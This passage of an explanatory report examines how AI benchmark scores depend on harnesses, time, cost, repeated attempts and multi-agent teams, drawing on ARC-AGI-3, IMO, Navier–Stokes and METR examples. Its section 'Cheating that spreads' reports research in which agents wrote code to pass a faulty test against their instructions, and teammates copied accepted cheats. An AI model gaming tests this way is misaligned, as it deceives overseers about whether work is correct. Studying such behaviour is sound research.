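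Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. Part of that gain came from rerunning games that had scored below 80, this time at a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result. But writing down a hypothesis and testing it is a general method, and the model still had to discover the rules.

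The foundation's main evidence against special harnesses comes from one built by a Duke University team, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the team had worked with, so the harness helped with at least one unfamiliar game. This counts against the foundation's conclusion that such gains do not carry over to games the designers have not seen. The result shows that a harness can help much more on some games than on others, which is a good reason to test it on many.

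François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, judges harnesses by their purpose. In remarks quoted in Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 agent harness benchmark scores 2026*, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that are available to every customer. What counts as a harness will change over time, as some techniques added to a model become part of it. The foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its models.

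A comparison with people also depends on what memory and tools the people had. The human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, but they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. A model that loses its reasoning after every action has less memory than the testers had, and one that writes its own search programs has tools they lacked. The Provider Adapter comes closest to their situation, since ARC Prize does not enable code or web search by default. The match is not exact, because a model can reread earlier moves word for word as long as they remain in its context window.

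In Pokémon, the text map substituted for visual ability by giving Gemini a description of what a player is supposed to see. Newer models managed without it in the later FireRed runs. A run from September 2026 leaves a similar doubt about whether a model could plan without help. Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of choices, finished Pokémon Red in under a week, according to its developer. But *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends. The run shows what the two systems can do together, but measuring Jev's own contribution would require a run without Claude.

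## The Mathematical Olympiad: time limits, costs and test conditions

The people who run a model in an exam choose its memory and tools, how long it works, how many attempts it makes and sometimes who marks its answers. Developers made these choices differently in 2024, 2025 and 2026, when their systems attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students.

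Each country sends up to six contestants under the age of 20. They work alone, with pen and paper, on three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants have to prove their results. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an article by the research institute Epoch AI. About the top 8% of contestants win gold medals.

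### From silver to a perfect score

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. Their 28 points would have earned a student a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language, and the systems did not keep to the students' time limits. They solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, according to the DeepMind announcement that Willison quotes.

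Software can check a formal proof line by line, so a system that writes such proofs can discard its own faulty attempts and keep trying. Translating a problem into formal language can also make it easier. Many Olympiad problems ask for an unknown number or formula, and if the translator writes the answer into the formal statement, the system only has to prove it. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) gives the 2025 problems in the proof-checking language Lean and argues that all developers who report formal results should use the same version.

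The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, called the 2024 result great work but noted that it had required a lot of computing power per problem and human help with translating the problems. He did not consider it directly comparable with the result of NuminaMath, a fully automated model that had recently won a prize for solving regional competition problems with orders of magnitude fewer resources.

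The conditions in 2025 were much closer to the students'. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Both worked in ordinary language, within the time limit and without tools or internet access. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google had also given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching the IMO. Students prepare with similar material but cannot consult notes during the exam.

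The two companies also had their proofs marked differently. OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to grade each proof, while Google used the contest's own graders, called coordinators. Google's grading still departed from the contest's normal procedure, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. Coordinators usually settle marks with a confidential marking scheme, the views of the team leaders and discussion among themselves, but in 2025 company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. The Himalaya Times (2025) reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score but cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them.

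In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers marked the solutions. These rules dealt with two of the doubts about 2025. But the companies worked to a deadline rather than in two supervised sessions, and press accounts mention no limit on attempts or computing power.

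Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, informally tested four systems on the problems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Das reported that all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

### Seven ways to change the exam

Shortly after the 2025 contest, Tao argued on Mastodon that it is misleading to treat a task as something current AI simply can or cannot do. What a system can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it receives, and with how people report the results. As an illustration, he imagined a team leader who changes the exam for six students in seven ways.

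The table lists each change beside its nearest equivalent in an AI run. One of these runs comes from MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on new contest problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) discusses the project.

| Change to the students' exam | Nearest equivalent in an AI run |
|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that makes months pass for the students during the exam | Up to three days per problem in 2024 |
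| The leader rewrites the problems in a format the students find easier | Translation into formal language in 2024 |
| Calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks and the internet | Proof-checking software for formal proofs |
| All six students work on the same problem and share their progress | Gemini's parallel exploration in 2025 |
| The leader suggests good approaches and steps in when a student is on the wrong track | The general hints given to Gemini, a much weaker form of help |
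| The leader submits only the best of the students' solutions | MathArena's selection of the best of 32 solutions |
| The leader withdraws the team unnoticed if no solution is good enough | A company that tests its model and does not publish the result |

In every case the students still write the solutions, but Tao thinks that students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these conditions. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the conditions. He also declined to comment on any result that a company reported itself without having disclosed its method before the contest.

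The thread is a thought experiment and does not measure these effects, but AI systems provide some evidence. For each problem, MathArena had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions and compare them in a knockout tournament until one remained, and it repeated this process four times. In at least one of the four attempts, the model solved one of the harder 2025 problems, and it earned substantial partial credit on two others. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also claimed a gold-level result from the same model, using a special harness and no further training. But the professor had not registered the method in advance, and Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified the result.

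Extra time raised one AI system's score from 8 to 12 on the Putnam, an American contest that gives university students six hours for 12 problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system had solved eight problems when the contest ended and solved the other four over the following days. Three of the solutions took 110, 185 and 165 minutes, more than seven and a half hours in total, so the system evidently worked on several problems at once. A student has to divide the six hours among the problems.

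Organizers can meet much of Tao's demand by publishing the conditions in advance. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence did so in 2026 for a separate competition between AI models. The competition's *Rules & Format* sets out who may enter, how the organizers evaluate and rank the models, and how they publish the results. It allows later corrections to the rules that do not substantially alter the format.

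### The reply that parallel work is part of the system

Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly when people compare one model with another. Mowshowitz thinks it is fair to count the many lines of reasoning an AI system runs at once, because it can also do this in ordinary use, just as nobody objects to a person using many neurons at once. Mowshowitz also thinks 99.99% of school students would still almost always score zero if they received nearly all of Tao's changes together, excluding proof checkers, internet searches and very strong hints.

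That figure is a guess, but the point behind it is sound. Choosing the best of six solutions helps only if one of them is good, so most of these changes raise the scores of people who can already do some of the mathematics. The argument is weakest for time, because Tao's imaginary machine could give a student years, and the student could use them to learn a lot of Olympiad mathematics from textbooks.

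The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can solve Olympiad problems can accept the 2025 results without knowing how many lines of reasoning ran in parallel. The number matters when ranking two systems a few points apart or claiming that a model is as good as a gold medallist. The mathematician Emily Riehl objects to this last kind of claim in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. A model that generates several solutions and submits the strongest resembles several students who work separately and then hand in one paper, which would probably raise students' scores too if the rules allowed it.

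A single submission does not show that a model and a student worked under comparable conditions, because the model may have written and rejected many drafts first. Students also reject drafts, but each student has to fit them into the same nine hours. If parallel work counts as part of the system, its cost should count too.

### Hours and dollars

Time and cost can separate systems that have the same score. Suppose three systems each score 42 on an Olympiad paper:

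| System | Score | Time | Cost | Rank by time | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 2.5 hours | $51 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 42 | 3.8 hours | $20 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 42 | 17.4 hours | $31 | 3 | 2 |

The three systems have the same score. A is the fastest and B is the cheapest. C is slower and more expensive than B, so a buyer who cares only about score, time and cost would never choose C over B. The choice between A and B depends on how much the buyer values time, since A saves 1.3 hours for an extra $31, or about $24 per hour. A and B finish well within the nine hours that students have, while C takes almost twice that long.

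But C's time may depend more on how the runs were scheduled than on the system itself. If the 17.4 hours are the sum of six runs of 2.9 hours, one for each problem, an operator could start all six at once and finish in 2.9 hours. C would then be faster than B, at the same cost and with the same proofs. Elapsed time and total time are the same for a student working alone, but they can differ for a system that runs in parallel, so a comparison by clock time has to state which one it uses and how many runs could take place at once.

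Clock time is also a poor guide to how much computing a problem took. AxiomProver used about 6 million tokens on a Putnam problem that took 185 minutes, and about 7 million on one that took 110 minutes.

Real prices also change the order. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and published the results in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Two AI models marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Four of the results were:

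| Model | Score out of 42 | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |

Claude Fable 5 had the second-highest score of the four and cost the most. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost by far the least, and although its score was the lowest, it still cleared that year's gold threshold of 29. The median student scored 16.

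Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, but the table gives the cost of only the best run. This hardly matters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, because a hundred runs would still cost less than one run of Claude Fable 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are much closer in price, so which of them was cheaper could depend on how many times each was run.

Points per dollar would not be a sensible overall ranking either. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned about 247 points per dollar and GPT-5.6 Sol about 13, but DeepSeek V4 Flash got only 2 of the 7 points on the last problem. Someone who needs a complete proof for that problem cannot get one by adding up partial solutions from several papers.

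Unreported failures can distort reported costs even more. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had solved ten research problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $20,000. A team leader's unnoticed withdrawal hides failures in the same way. The $2,000 figure was also an estimate, based on OpenAI's prices for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

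Price is most useful to a buyer who wants to know what a proof costs today under given terms. It is less useful for comparing abilities, since a company can halve its price overnight without changing the model. Comparisons with students are harder still, and Cline's table gives no dollar figure for the median student's result. The price of a run excludes what the developer spent on training, just as the cost of a student's nine hours would exclude years of practice.

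### What a perfect score hides

A test cannot rank test-takers who all reach the highest possible score, a limitation called the *ceiling effect*. A perfect score shows that a system solved these six problems, but not how much harder a problem it could have solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 in Cline's test. Astra solved ten research problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, but on the same Olympiad paper it could at best have tied with Sol.

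A single perfect score is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that solves each problem of this kind nine times in ten has a 53% chance of solving all six. Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's run and 35 in Cline's, even though Cline kept its best result on each problem. The harness, the instructions and the marking may all have contributed to the difference. When scores are close to the maximum, these effects can easily be larger than the gap between two systems. The one-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came from the marking of one problem.

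Contestants can also get equal marks for solving a problem in different ways. The first problem of 2025 concerned a triangular arrangement of points that contestants had to cover with straight lines. A person can see that, in all but the smallest cases, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs checking. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, makes this reduction in one sentence. According to Epoch AI, the Google and OpenAI models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step, probably because they lacked spatial intuition. Their proofs were correct and rightly got full marks. But the marks alone do not show that the models might struggle with a geometric problem that has no convenient algebraic solution.

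Even when systems score below the maximum, a test can separate them only if it has problems of the right difficulty. Chen rates Olympiad problems on a scale on which 50 is extremely hard. In 2025 the models solved five problems, rated from 5 to 25, but not the sixth, rated 50, so their ability could lie anywhere between 25 and 50. DeepMind's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI concludes that the 2025 models had not clearly caught up with that system, although they scored 35 points and it scored 28.

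The rise to 42 in 2026 is stronger evidence of progress. The gold threshold fell from 35 to 29, which suggests that the exam was harder for students around that level, although seven students got perfect scores, up from five the year before.

Results by difficulty level reveal more than a total score because they indicate where a system's ability ends, as long as the test still has a level the system cannot solve. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* sorts problems from several contests by difficulty. In 2025, the available results suggested that models could solve nearly all problems at level 8, but no model had solved either of the two problems at level 9.

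Test-makers can restore a ranking by adding harder problems or tightening the conditions. A spending limit would work much like AlphaStar's limit on actions. If the models had worked exactly as they did in their best runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro would have tied for first in Cline's comparison under a limit of $1 per paper, with 30 points each. Under a $4 limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would have won with 42. The more expensive models might also have scored well on a smaller budget, but Cline did not test this.

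## Ten thousand agents on one problem: what copying adds

A spending limit also caps how many copies of a model can work on a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a single mathematical problem, and about 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours. An *agent* here is a copy of a model whose harness lets it work by itself for hours, for example by running code and reading documents. No mathematician can be copied 10,000 times, so it is unclear whether to compare the result with the work of one person, a team or a whole field.

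The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents proved a flow can break down this way if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, and OpenAI denied this.

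### How the agents worked

OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that flows can break down. Further groups worked on the other open Millennium problems and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations for a fluid without internal friction, in about 50 hours.

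OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used the company's coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

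People therefore decided which problem to concentrate on and what information passed between the groups. OpenAI has not published how well 1,000 agents would have done, so nobody outside the company can say how much the other 9,000 added.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running. This is probably an upper limit, because the 88 hours began when OpenAI launched the first agents and others joined later. The human equivalent depends heavily on what one counts:

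| What one counts | The run | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 880,000 | 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year |
| Text | 130 billion tokens | about 1,500 years of nonstop typing at 120 words a minute |
| Money | $3 million (assumed) | 20 years of a mathematician who costs $150,000 a year |

The amounts in the last row are only examples. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The typing figure is the least meaningful, because the tokens probably include long chains of reasoning that a mathematician would not write down.

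The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included decades of papers on the problem. If the agents are compared with the whole field, much of the field's work therefore counts on both sides.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Copies are easiest to analyse when they work separately and a perfect checker recognizes any correct solution. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

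chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. A 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts, so 10,000 independent attempts would be enough for a problem that a single attempt solves three times in 10,000. Because doubling the number of copies compensates for halving *p*, some scales can express extra copies as bits of difficulty.

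Real results improve more slowly than the formula predicts when *p* is an average across problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. The share of problems the model solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If *p* had been 15.9% for every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them after 50 attempts. Evidently *p* was high for some problems and close to zero for many others. If *p* is zero for a problem, the formula gives a zero chance of solving it with any number of copies.

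### Choosing the right answer

The 63% above is the chance that at least one of the 100 solutions is correct. Without a checker, someone has to find a correct one, and picking at random succeeds only 1% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when *p* is 1%.

Many checkers are imperfect. If a checker always accepts correct solutions but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and the tester keeps the first solution it accepts, then

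chance that the accepted solution is correct = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so with *p* and *f* both at 1%, the accepted solution is correct only about half the time, however many attempts the tester runs. A stronger model with a *p* of 60% would do better in a single attempt without any checker.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this problem in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They checked programs with *unit tests*, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. They then ran the programs that passed through a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

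The researchers also calculated how many attempts were worth making if a wrong program that passes does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. Problems with no passing program after many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

Lean avoids this trap because it rejects invalid proofs, although people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question. This is one reason mathematics suits large numbers of copies better than, say, writing a business plan.

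### Errors that copies share

Attempts by copies are not fully independent because the copies share the same weights. If the model learned a false theorem in training, all 10,000 copies start with that error.

Suppose a model has learned the necessary trick for only one problem in ten. Each attempt at one of those problems has a 10% chance of success, and attempts at the others always fail. The average success rate is still 1%, as before, but 100 attempts now solve only 10% of the problems instead of 63%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

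The loss is also large when copies average their numerical estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* copies is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, ten thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones. Giving copies different instructions can lower the correlation, and OpenAI did encourage its groups to try different approaches.

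### One long run or several short ones

An agent can spend a fixed number of hours on one attempt or split them among several shorter ones. RE-Bench, a 2024 test by Wijk and colleagues, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks within budgets of several hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that the best number of independent attempts depended on the agent, so giving every agent the same number could favour some of them.

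Later research supports this. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of speeding up the software that runs AI models, compared one long run with two or four shorter runs that together used the same amount of time on graphics chips. The short runs were competitive on small components, but one long run worked better on larger modules and whole systems. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

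*SEAR* (2026), a study of agents on simulated robot tasks, suggests that the value of extra attempts depends on whether each one has enough time to succeed. It compared one 60-minute session with the best of three 20-minute attempts. The long session did better when a model usually needed more than 20 minutes for its first success. In that case, stopping at 20 minutes makes *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, almost zero, so making three attempts hardly helps.

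Long sessions waste time if progress stops early. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on a machine-learning task for 12 hours. Their mean score was 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after 12, so two separate six-hour attempts made better use of the time.

*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for dividing a budget between more agents and more time, with diminishing returns to both. The formula assumes that enough of either will always lead to a perfect score, so it cannot describe a task on which *p* stays at zero.

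### Sharing partial progress

Communication can help far more than extra attempts if agents can check their progress. Suppose a proof has ten steps that must be done in order, and an agent gets one try at each step, with a 50% chance of success. It completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so if ten agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%.

Now suppose the ten agents all try each step, check the results and continue together from any success. At least one of them succeeds at a given step 99.9% of the time, so the group completes all ten steps 99% of the time. The steps must still be done in order, so the group takes as long as a single agent that succeeds every time.

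*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents in each team shared a log of their findings and had no assigned roles. Teams of five finished games in 8.0% of attempts, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match the teams, and together they produced 4.9 times as many tokens as a team.

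In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five won 65% of the time. The 64 failures are statistically compatible with a single-agent success rate *p* of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, five agents working separately would have won only about 21% of the time. Communication must have changed what each agent could do, whereas the formula for independent attempts assumes that it doesn't.

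However, teams of five achieved complete wins in only four of the 25 games. In the two games where Park and colleagues varied the budget, five agents that had to share one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent. Communication also had no advantage over separate attempts on a set of computer tasks where agents could not reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better.

These limits help explain the mixed results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organization. The members of each team had to split a computing budget equal to a single agent's. Using a team had an average effect close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect varied enormously between tasks.

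In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. In a planning game about crafting objects, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent would look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job, and used up its budget on messages.

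Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. That threshold is less certain. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score automatically produces a downward slope, because the gain is measured from that score. If a single agent scores too high by luck, the team's gain over it looks too small, so the slope would appear even if teams helped equally at every level of single-agent ability.

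### How large a team should be

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of team size by dividing 100 agents in different ways. They ran copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on 12 automatically scored tasks and kept the best result each time. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers tested a single team of 100 on only four tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

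The explanation combines the average quality of an attempt with the benefit of choosing among several. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

expected best of *N* attempts = *μ* + *σ* *a*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*N*</sub> is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the machine-learning task above, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5:

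- **100 separate agents:** 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- **Ten teams of ten:** 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 counts as one attempt, so its expected score is the mean for teams of that size. On all four tasks, that mean was lower than the mean for teams of 64.

One likely reason is that teammates copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but a large team may settle on one approach too soon, whereas separate teams can make different mistakes.

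The evidence about very large teams is limited. Wang and colleagues ran each size above ten only one to five times per task. The message board in their largest teams listed only new and unread posts, so a better board might support a larger team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that adding agents in web development first improved token efficiency and then reduced it. OpenAI's run shows that a group of 10,000 can succeed, but not that this was an efficient size.

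### Cheating that spreads

Copies can pass on bad methods as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

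Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which could produce part of the pattern in the networks. Vaid therefore also varied what the record contained. When it contained one accepted cheat instead of none, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. The agents' weights never changed, so the difference came from what they read.

Copies can also go wrong together without communicating. Vaid told 68 single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 team agents who were not told this and saw an empty record, 4 cheated. One sentence in a shared prompt can apparently affect a large share of the copies at once.

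The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. For the models that copied cheats, a tester cannot treat agreement among 50 agents as 50 independent judgments. A faulty checker does more harm in a team than among agents working separately, because a cheat that passes looks like progress worth sharing.

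### Copying the weights or the memory

An operator can copy a model's *weights* alone, which gives a fresh instance that knows nothing about the current job, or also copy its *memory state*, which includes everything the original has read and tried.

Copying memory can save a lot of work. Suppose an agent needs ten hours to read the literature on a problem and two hours for each attempt. One hundred fresh instances making one attempt each would need 1,200 agent-hours. If one instance did the reading and the operator then copied it 100 times, the total would be 210.

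The copies would also inherit any mistake made during those ten hours. If there is a 30% chance that the first instance rules out the only workable method, the group has at most a 70% chance of success, however many copies the operator makes. Fresh instances would each have a separate chance of avoiding that mistake. Copying can still help when there is a reliable way to choose what to copy. *Long-Horizon Scaling* reports that Cai and colleagues repeatedly branched new runs from the best one so far, and that this method beat both single runs and the best of several independent runs for the same amount of computing.

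Vaid's experiments show that the kind of copy also affects behaviour. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% cheated. Most of the habit depended on the conversation, so copying the full memory state would presumably have copied the habit too.

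Colleagues with the same education are a rough human equivalent of copied weights, but people have no equivalent of copied memory. In OpenAI's run, agents received the Euler solution and a digest of other groups' ideas, which is something between the two.

### A person, a team or a field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed* superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Copying leads most directly to the collective form, because it adds instances without improving any of them.

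It is hard to tell from results alone whether a system succeeded because of more copies, more time or a better model. When five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 won a game that no single copy had won, an observer who saw only the result might have credited a smarter model. To separate the causes, a tester would have to vary the number of copies, their time and the model.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by its results, regardless of which of these forms produces them. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so about ten times as fast and on virtually all kinds of task. The experts may use only 2010 technology, so that they can't meet the challenge by building a superintelligence first.

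Even 10,000 experts would work about 200 million hours over ten years, roughly 230 times the agent-hours of the Navier–Stokes run. But the bar concerns what a system achieves, not how long it works. Although the run solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years, this does not settle how it compares with the imagined experts, because probably far fewer people have ever worked on the problem, and never as one coordinated group. Nobody can hire the experts to find out, so the bar is better for explaining what the word means than for testing a system.

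### Choosing what to score

A tester can score one instance, as many instances as a fixed budget buys, or the largest group a developer can run, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues asked agents to write a long mathematical proof in formal language. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents. But for the price of five Sol agents, eight such teams scored 52.0 points, against 47.9 for Sol.

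The *largest feasible group* is the right unit for a government or rival company that wants to know what a developer could achieve with all its resources. The human counterpart is a field or a very large project. Runs at this scale are too expensive to repeat often, and developers choose which problems to attempt. OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems, moved agents to the one that looked most promising, and solved it. We can't reliably estimate a success rate for such problems from that result, or learn much from it about how well one instance of the model does mathematics.

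A *fixed budget* suits a buyer, or anyone asking which system uses its resources better. The tester has to say whether the budget is in money, tokens or hours, because these can diverge widely, as the table of human equivalents above shows. Each side should be free to divide the budget as it likes, whether among ten small teams of agents or a few human specialists, as long as it decides before seeing the results. The size of the budget can also change which system leads. In *Infrathon*, Astra led after a quarter of the available time, but Claude led at the halfway point and stayed ahead.

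*One instance* is the closest match to one person and the best unit for questions about ability. It still needs a definition, because some products run several lines of reasoning in parallel for a single request. To measure an instance's reliability, a tester should run it many times from the same starting point and report the average, which estimates *p*. The best of those runs measures what that many attempts can achieve together, so it should be compared with a human score from the same number of people.

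## Measuring AI by the time a task takes humans

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a problem's difficulty by timing skilled people on it, whereas tokens, dollars and agent-hours measure what a system uses to solve it. A model's *time horizon* is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This puts very different systems on one scale, including a 2019 model that could do little more than pick out a file name and a 2026 model that completes large programming projects.

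### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. **Time people on each task.** METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour.
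2. **Run the AI on the same tasks.** Each agent attempted every task about eight times. Software scored the results, and an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.
3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, describes how the agent's success rate falls as the logarithm of the human time rises.
4. **Read off the horizon.** This is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

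The formula for the curve is

chance of success = *σ*(*β* (log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%.

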